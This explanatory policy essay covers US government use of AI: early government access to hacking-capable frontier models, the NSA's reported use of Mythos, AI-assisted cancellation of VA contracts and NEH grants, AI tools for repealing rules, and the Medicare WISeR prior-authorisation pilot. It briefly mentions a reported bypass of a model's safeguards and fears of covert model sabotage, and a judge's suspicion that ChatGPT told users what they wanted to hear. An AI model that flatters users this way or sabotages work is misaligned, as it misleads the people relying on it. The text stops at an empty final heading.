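The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls a model with advanced hacking ability a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold. Agencies develop the tests in a classified process. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

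The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. A hospital that is not a partner could therefore get the model well over a month after the NSA. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of flaws, checks them and helps distribute patches. Without one, several agencies and companies might scan the same program and send its maker the same report. The order required CISA, the civilian cyber agency, to issue directives for federal networks and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order states that its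 section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### What has been done, and by whom

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws. It named no participating companies and gave no figures for how many flaws had been repaired or how long repairs took. Outsiders would need those figures to judge Gold Eagle.

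The terms of early access are even less clear. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models were covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

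There is no official list of companies that have signed up to the August framework. Some developers have given the government early access to their models, but this does not show that they have signed up. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre try models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, which prefers that arrangement to a new regulator. OpenAI also showed the government GPT-5.6 before launching it in June.

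Anthropic's separate programme, Project Glasswing, gives trusted organisations early access to Mythos. Around the time of the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in water and healthcare, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Defenders therefore do not depend entirely on the government for early access.

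### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which barred Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early 2026. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. Reuters could not immediately verify this, but its report, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), also relayed a claim that use was spreading within the department.

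The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos to attack as well as defend, with about half a dozen Anthropic staff working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper cited "people familiar with the arrangement". Neither report names a target or an operation, and it is not publicly established whether Cyber Command, the military's own hacking force, also uses the model. CISA's known role is defensive. Its acting director said in the spring that the agency was preparing a directive on AI-enabled threats.

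If the reports are right, the department was telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security while one of the department's most secretive agencies relied on them. These positions can be partly reconciled, since a commander may refuse to depend on a supplier during a battle while specialists try the same supplier's model on an isolated network. But the department also argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model, and an agency that believed this would have little reason to invite the company's engineers in.

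Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows limited waivers where national security requires them.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

When a spy agency finds a software flaw, it can report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it for its own use. Keeping it may let the agency read a hostile government's messages and learn of an attack in advance. But American offices usually run the same software, and they stay exposed as long as the agency says nothing.

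The government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the flaw's value to intelligence against the harm it could do if someone else found it. The best-known failure came the same year, after someone stole and published a tool the NSA had used for years to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it. The episode is evidence against keeping flaws secret, but also against assuming that disclosure solves the problem quickly.

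AI changes this decision in two ways. The first is the number of flaws it can find. Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company can report flaws directly to the software's makers without going through the government's process, but an agency running a similar model could find a comparable number. If officials can properly consider 10 flaws a week, 2,000 would take them almost four years, and each flaw would remain unrepaired while it waited. Under a better rule, the government would send each flaw to the software's maker within days unless an agency asked to keep it secret. If agencies asked to keep 2% of them, officials would have 40 cases to consider, which would take four weeks. The makers, some of whom are volunteers, would then have the backlog to repair.

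Second, flaws will probably not stay secret as long. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw. Over a year, the chance is about 11%, and an agency might reasonably take that risk. If a good model raises the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance is about 93%. These rates are invented, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises once several countries have similar models.

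In December the government chose partial disclosure. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not say which systems were affected. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Withholding the details is easier to defend here than for an ordinary flaw, because replacing an encryption method can take years and a full description would help attackers during that time. But without the details, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA is protecting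 users or an intelligence source.

### What 30 days is worth

Suppose a flaw takes 30 days to patch, including the time to write and install the fix. Defenders find the flaw the day they get a new model, and a rival finds it 10 days after getting an equally good one.

| Defenders' head start | Time the government keeps the flaw | Patch in place | Rival finds the flaw | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
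| None | None | Day 30 | Day 10 | 20 |
| 30 days | None | Day 30 | Day 40 | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 days | Day 60 | Day 40 | 20 |
| 30 days | 90 days | Day 120 | Day 40 | 80 |

Early access removes all 20 days of exposure, with 10 days to spare. But if the government keeps the flaw secret for the whole 30 days, users are exposed for as long as if nobody had a head start, and each further day of secrecy adds a day of exposure.

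The order does not specify which of these will happen, and it does not require officials to tell Gold Eagle about flaws they find during early access. It allows confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect the company's model, and the 2017 charter allows exceptions where agreements with outside partners restrict disclosure. Officials could perhaps combine the two to keep a flaw out of the usual review, though there is no evidence that they have.

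The example also assumes that the rival has to wait for the model's release, but a foreign government might have its own model or use an open-weight one, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open-weight models between four and seven months behind the leading closed models, depending on the test. That lag gives defenders much more time than the order does, provided they have access to the closed models and use them.

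### Hospitals, the NSA and the companies

Large banks and software makers stand to gain the most from early access because they have staff who can act on a report the same day. A rural hospital may depend on an outside contractor and be unable to switch off equipment that patients are using. If it needs 90 days to install a patch instead of 30, a rival who finds the flaw on day 40 has 50 days to exploit it, even if defenders had a head start and nobody kept the flaw secret. Money for technicians may help such places more than access to a frontier model. They still benefit when someone fixes software that updates automatically, which is probably the strongest argument for early access.

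However, the NSA's director decides which models the government should see early, and the agency also attacks foreign networks. The order lets companies attach conditions on use, so a developer could in principle restrict early access to defensive use, but few may try after what happened to Anthropic. Supporters of offensive use argue that rivals will use their own models the same way. They are probably right. That justifies giving the NSA a good model, but it does not require the agency to keep secret the flaws in software that American hospitals also use.

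The risk that early access gives the government power over companies is better documented. On June 12, ten days after the order stated that it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covering everyone abroad and all foreigners in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide while it discussed how to restore them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision "entirely arbitrary", with no agreed test behind it, and said it was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

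Critics with different politics regard the programme as licensing in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress takes this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as does the technology-minded Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The legal basis is also doubtful. An article in Just Security argues that a compulsory system would need authority from Congress, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that export law is poorly suited to controlling models, partly because the department had itself rescinded the rule that would have covered their weights.

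The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The December tests make that easier to believe, since a government could reasonably want to examine first a model that can take over a hardened network for $168. A 12-day delay is also a modest burden if officials use it to repair software. The government has not made public what officials did during those 12 days or the criteria for approval. A company waiting for permission to sell its next model therefore has a reason to please the same officials in other matters, including the terms of its military sales.

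## AI used to cancel contracts and review regulations

More than a year before the order on hacking models, officials in civilian agencies were using older and cheaper models to help decide which contracts, grants and rules the government should drop. Many of these officials worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk initially ran. In February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants with DOGE's help.

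### The veterans' contract review

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and had, by its own count, 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started work there for DOGE on March 17, 2025. The next day, he used AI to help him write a tool to find contracts the department could do without. He labelled these contracts "munchable". ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its findings in June.

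The tool handled each contract in two steps:

1. It sent a language model the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, and asked for the contract number, total value and other details.
2. It sent the same opening pages again and asked whether the contract was munchable, and why.

Lavingia told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag "soft services", anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. He did not define DEI or "core medical" services. The model was also supposed to judge whether prices were reasonable, but it had no other prices to compare them with.

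The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it copied an irrelevant number from the page. The model didn't need to extract the values at all, because the correct ones were already in a public database. Sorting the list by value would have exposed the repeated figure. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

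The mistakes about which contracts mattered were more serious. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. When it failed to extract any of the details it needed from another contract, it treated the contract as administrative support and flagged it. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica examined the instructions and found clarifications addressing past errors only for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

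Lavingia blamed a lack of time and the older OpenAI models available through the VA. Today's models could read whole contracts and would misread far fewer numbers, but someone would still have to tell them which services a hospital can do without.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply act on its output. The department said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times, but many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final choice. In an earlier round, before the tool existed, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters.

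ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The true number may be higher, because the department had not given Congress a full list. VA officials put all cancellations at nearly 600, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, later wrote that AI had played a prominent role in choosing them. That probably overstates AI's role, because the VA had announced 585 cancellations on March 3, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. It had already shortened that list from about 875 after objections.

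### Errors at scale

Suppose a tool reviews 10,000 contracts, of which 1,000 are wasteful, and correctly classifies 95% of the wasteful contracts and 95% of the useful ones. It flags 950 wasteful contracts and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 useful contracts, so about a third of the 1,400 flagged contracts are mistakes.

The number of those mistakes that people catch depends on the number of reviewers. If checking a contract properly takes two hours, one person can check 80 contracts in four 40-hour weeks.

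| Reviewers | Flagged contracts checked | Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 129 | 321 |
| 10 | 800 | 257 | 193 |
| 18 | 1,400 | 450 | 0 |

These figures are for reviewers who pick contracts at random and notice every mistake in the ones they read. If automation bias made them notice only two thirds of the mistakes, 18 reviewers would still leave 150 wrong flags in place. They would also never find the 50 wasteful contracts the tool missed, because nobody would read the unflagged ones.

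An agency also has to decide whether to keep or cancel contracts that nobody has time to check. If it keeps them, having too few reviewers only reduces the savings. If it cancels them and has only five reviewers, it would cancel 321 useful contracts.

Checking the 2,000 flagged contracts at the VA, at two hours each, would have taken 25 people four weeks, which is not much for a department with nearly 500,000 employees. Testing a random sample of 20 beforehand would have taken even less time. If a third of the flags were wrong, that sample would have had more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong flag.

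### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives, DOGE staff copied a chatbot's answers directly into their lists of grants to cancel. In the first days of April 2025, they terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued, and the government admitted in court that DOGE had used ChatGPT. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

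The endowment's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to DEI. Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE employees in charge, then gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

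ChatGPT answered yes for restoring the oldest building in Albany, because the project celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and for preserving old Boston Pops concert recordings. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme on war literature for veterans in West Texas, because that one "focuses on veterans". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers its users wanted. The words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any history project has some connection to a group's culture.

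By McMahon's count, 1,057 grants were terminated because of the DEI label. Several hundred others were terminated without it, and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, testified that the aim was a "clean slate". DOGE therefore seems to have used ChatGPT at least partly to find reasons for cancellations it already wanted, so a more accurate model might have saved few of the grants.

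McDonald did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale for linking it to DEI.

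On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not prohibit all use of AI to review grants. If officials had read every application themselves and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, the government would presumably still have lost.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a related dispute over University of California research grants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. That refusal set no precedent, so it does not decide the humanities appeal.

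### Repealing and drafting rules

DOGE also wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to the Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. An AI tool would review about 200,000 rules and pick out those no longer required by law. Agencies were to finish their lists by September 1, 2025, and DOGE would combine them into a "delete list" of 100,000 rules, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

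The Department of Housing and Urban Development tried out a tool called SweetREX, which was probably the same software or closely related to it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes it from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The tool recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would decide. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet, so an employee who ran out of time would in effect have agreed to the deletion.

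DOGE also claimed that the tool could cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments from about 36 hours to 2.4, a saving of 93%. The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System* gives the same percentage for the deregulation tool's effect on review work as a whole. The 36-hour figure is hard to believe, because it would leave about 1.3 seconds to read each comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviews there often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue fairly quickly. The real saving could therefore be larger than DOGE claimed, but only if 2.4 hours is enough to check the results.

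The Transportation Department went further and planned to have Google's Gemini draft new rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

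| Project | Target | Claimed saving | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's government-wide plan | Eliminate about 100,000 rules by January 2026 | 93% of review work | Nothing close to 100,000 repeals by the deadline |
| Housing department trial | Review every housing rule | At least 90% of rulemaking time | Decisions on 1,083 sections, but no repeal publicly traced to the tool |
| Transportation department drafting | A complete draft in 30 days | 80% to 90% of the writing | One unpublished aviation rule drafted by January 2026 |

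The housing department reached its 1,083 decisions in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The figure measures how fast the tool produced recommendations, not how many rules the department repealed. The department's public inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX.

### The duty to give reasons

An agency can make a list of unwanted rules in two weeks, but it usually cannot repeal them that quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision, whether it is making a rule or repealing one. A court can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

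In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. Officials had explained their doubts about the seat belts but had not considered requiring airbags alone. In a 2019 case about the census, the court added that the explanation must be the agency's genuine reason.

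Agencies must also answer significant comments, roughly those that raise a point serious enough to change the decision if correct. They do not have to answer every comment, and one reply is enough for a thousand copies of the same complaint. An engineer's comment that identifies a flaw in the safety data, however, may need a detailed answer.

Most of these answers and explanations appear in the preamble, the long introduction published with a rule. The presenter at the Transportation Department's demonstration reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad" that Gemini could write. Judges look in the preamble for the agency's reasons, so leaving it to a model is risky.

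DOGE also asked its tool too narrow a question. Congress often lets an agency choose whether to regulate, so a rule can be lawful and useful even though no statute requires it. To justify repealing such a rule, the agency would still have to consider what might happen without it. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use a "good cause" exception to skip the comment period when repealing rules they considered clearly unlawful. That exception does not cover a rule just because no statute requires it.

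Models can help with other parts of the work:

- **Sorting comments.** A model can group identical letters and pick out those with new evidence. People still need to check what it sets aside. If 200 out of 100,000 comments are significant and the model finds 95% of them, it misses 10, and one unanswered comment could be enough to lose a lawsuit.
- **Finding obsolete text.** A model can search for expired dates, abolished offices and references to repealed laws, all of which a person can quickly verify. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services said an AI search of its regulations had found nearly 300 broken citations.

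A model can also draft an explanation, just as junior staff have long drafted text for officials to sign, but the official must have weighed the evidence and actually hold the reason given. If officials decide first and then ask a model for a justification, the result may be well written but contrived.

The legal check is weaker for contracts. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience if it pays certain costs, and it does not have to publish its reasons or invite comments. A court is less likely to correct the mistakes of a tool like Lavingia's, so careful review inside the agency matters more.

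### Backlogs and lost expertise

The tools address a shortage of time. Lavingia said nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and agencies have rules that no one has reread for decades. The VA receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one in early 2025. A small pilot had helped it decide 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and officials hoped to reach 30% with more automation and other changes. If a model can gather the evidence for simple claims, staff have more time for the difficult ones.

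Another advantage of written instructions is that outsiders can inspect them. Lavingia published a version of his code, and experts could point to the lines that caused particular mistakes. An official who cancels a contract on a hunch may leave no comparable record.

But agencies were losing many of the people who could check the output. By January 2026 the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. In early 2025 the VA aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. That July it dropped the plan for mass layoffs and expected to lose nearly 30,000 people through attrition instead. During a hiring freeze, Lavingia's tool flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could do.

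The 30-day deadline was another case of officials rushing to adopt AI when there was no crisis. More time would have helped the VA check its list, but it would have helped much less at the humanities endowment, where Fox and Cavanaugh overruled the acting chairman when he pointed out mistakes.

It can also be hard to find out who made a decision. One of the endowment's directors told grant recipients that "this was not an agency decision", although the notices carried the acting chairman's name. Fox could not explain how ChatGPT had interpreted the question. A scholar who wanted to challenge a cancellation had nobody to ask for the reason, and the record the government first gave the court left out the use of ChatGPT.

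DOGE selected and cancelled the grants within about three weeks of its first meeting with the endowment's leaders. Some recipients had taken leave from their jobs to do the funded work. They won a final ruling from McMahon 13 months after the cancellations. The ruling did not reopen the endowment's closed offices and programmes. ACLS, one of the scholarly associations that sued, is contesting those closures in a separate appeal (ACLS, 2026).

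## AI review of treatment requests in Medicare

DOGE used AI tools to assess contracts, grants and rules. Since January 2026, a federal pilot has also used AI to help decide whether the government will pay for a patient's treatment, such as a steroid injection for back pain.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which the government pays to cover them. Private plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first.

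Traditional Medicare has required prior authorisation only for a short list of services, including some outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance trips. It mostly pays bills after treatment, through regional contractors who check only a small percentage of them before paying, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). To start the pilot, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, waived legal provisions that could be read as limiting its power to require prior authorisation or to let outside companies handle it.

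### Waste and fraud

A doctor who earns a fee for every service has a reason to provide more of them, and traditional Medicare does little to stop unnecessary ones in advance. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that needless procedures can harm patients through pain, bleeding or infection, and that some providers abuse Medicare by selling expensive items to people who may not benefit.

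Its most striking example is skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover chronic wounds. Medicare's spending on them rose from roughly $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. But *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, attributes most of that growth to rising prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect. A separate change to payment rates should cut the spending by nearly 90%. KFF therefore expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year. The 25% estimate is also a poor guide to what the pilot could save, because it covers the whole health system and estimates of that size usually include high prices and excess paperwork.

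### How a request becomes a decision

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose six technology companies from 66 applicants and gave each one state. The model covers services including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. CMS left out emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. In April it postponed the review of two services, one of them deep brain stimulation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

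CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends the patient's records to the company, directly or through the regional contractor.
2. The company uses AI or similar software to help check the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible.
3. If the request seems to fall short, a licensed clinician must review it before the company refuses.
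4. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

Doctors can also treat the patient without submitting a request first. The company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid.

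A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. A patient who wants to appeal must first get a treatment that Medicare has already declined to cover, and may end up paying for it. People who cannot take that risk have to rely on their doctor to resubmit the request.

CMS has not explained what data the companies used to train their software or how often the software is wrong, and it is unclear whether any of it uses a frontier model. The clinician's review is the main protection against software errors, but automation bias could lead clinicians to accept them.

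### What a refusal earns

CMS pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they earn nothing extra by refusing. It pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that stands, it makes this calculation:

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings that the regional contractors were already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

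If a treatment costs Medicare $5,000 on average, the discount is 4% and the company has a top quality score, the company earns $5,000 × 0.96 × 0.25 = $1,200 for a refusal. It earns nothing for an approval but still pays for the review.

The rules allow the company to be paid for a refusal only if the treatment failed to meet Medicare's criteria. In practice, the company earns the same $1,200 for a wrong refusal unless somebody finds the mistake. It loses the money if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. If the chance of either is r, the company earns an average of (1 − r) × $1,200 per wrong refusal. The average penalty for a wrong refusal would have to be at least that large to remove the gain. If audits catch only some wrong refusals, the penalty for each one they catch must be larger.

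| Chance that a wrong refusal is reversed | Average gain, and penalty needed to cancel it | Penalty per case if audits catch 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| 50% | $600 | $12,000 |
| 80% | $240 | $4,800 |

These figures leave out the extra cost of refusing. A clinician has to review each refusal, and the company pays for every resubmission but can be paid only once per patient for a service. If this adds $100 per refusal, the average gain in the last row falls to $140. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists these costs among the agency's safeguards, and they make it unprofitable to refuse cheap treatments carelessly. They matter much less for expensive treatments, or when the doctor gives up after the first refusal.

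The quality multiplier does little to deter wrong refusals. For example, a company might make 1,000 correct refusals worth $1,200 each, or $1.2 million in total. If it added enough wrong refusals to fall from the best quality band to the worst, it would lose 10% of its pay, but 112 additional refusals that nobody overturned would make up the loss.

CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. The threat of losing several years of business would probably deter a company far more than a 10% cut, provided the company believes CMS would carry it out.

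The incentive does not prove that any company has refused care for profit. Companies must exempt from review doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved, and may set a lower approval threshold. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, chose 80%, according to its *WISeR Model*. Virtix gave up possible payments for refusals by doing so, but it also saved the cost of reviewing many requests it would have approved.

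### A rushed start

CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. These details come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

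CMS soon complained to four of the six companies. Its letters cover January to March and became public in October, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company | Complaint from CMS | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
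| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters, as of late February | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None released |

The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies and had found serious problems within weeks, but not how many patients went without care they needed.

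Doctors' feedback on Innovaccer gives some idea of the harm. One described patients calling the office "crying in pain" while they waited, and another had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. A status report among the records EFF released mentions a request that went unanswered for 83 days. People with bad experiences are more likely to give feedback, so the responses cannot show how common these delays were.

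A survey of hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, for procedures that patients used to receive within about two. The 16 hospitals surveyed belonged to only three systems, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who has criticised the pilot, published the results.

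### Fewer treatments

In October, the leading medical journal JAMA published the best evidence of the pilot's overall effect, a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared medical records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months.

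Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about health insurance, adds in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) that use of other services did not change significantly. That makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. He also notes that the data included patients outside Medicare. If half the injections went to people in traditional Medicare and nobody else's use changed, a 15% drop overall would mean a 30% drop in traditional Medicare.

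His headline, that the programme reduced low-value care, goes further than the study. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients' treatment may only have been delayed, which would fit the smaller gap in the second three months. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Results for each state would help show whether refusals caused the drop. If use fell in Ohio while Innovaccer was approving every request, refusals could not have been the reason there.

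A drop in treatments can also save Medicare less than the payment formula counts, because the formula does not subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead. For example, if Medicare avoids a $5,000 procedure, pays the company $1,200 and spends $2,000 on other treatment for the same pain, it saves $1,800, but the company's pay is based on averted spending of $4,800.

### Refusals and reversals

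Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to the records EFF released. Companies can also refuse requests that have technical errors or missing documents, so some refusals may have had nothing to do with medical need.

In Texas, the company approved 62% of requests initially and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis relayed by AASM, a sleep medicine association. About 58% of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. The meaning of "human review" is unclear, since a clinician should have checked every refusal before the company issued it. Medicare Advantage plans approve about 92% of requests nationally, but they review many routine services. CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate is not by itself a sign of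 error.

Private plans have a longer record of appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers told the government that they refused about 6.4% of requests in 2023, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals and won about 82% of the appeals. That works out to roughly 117 appeals and 96 reversals for every 1,000 refusals.

The 82% figure is a poor estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and insurers sometimes reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a missing document. In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of refused Medicare Advantage requests and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a better estimate because the auditors chose the cases themselves. Appeals alone could not reveal which refusals were wrong.

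Neither figure isolates the effect of algorithms, and the evidence on particular tools is mostly disputed. A 2023 lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut short patients' nursing home care. The plaintiffs base that rate on successful appeals, but very few patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. ProPublica reported the same year that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment of simple claims. Those reviews took place after treatment, but they show that a doctor can sign a refusal without reading the file.

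### What CMS has not published

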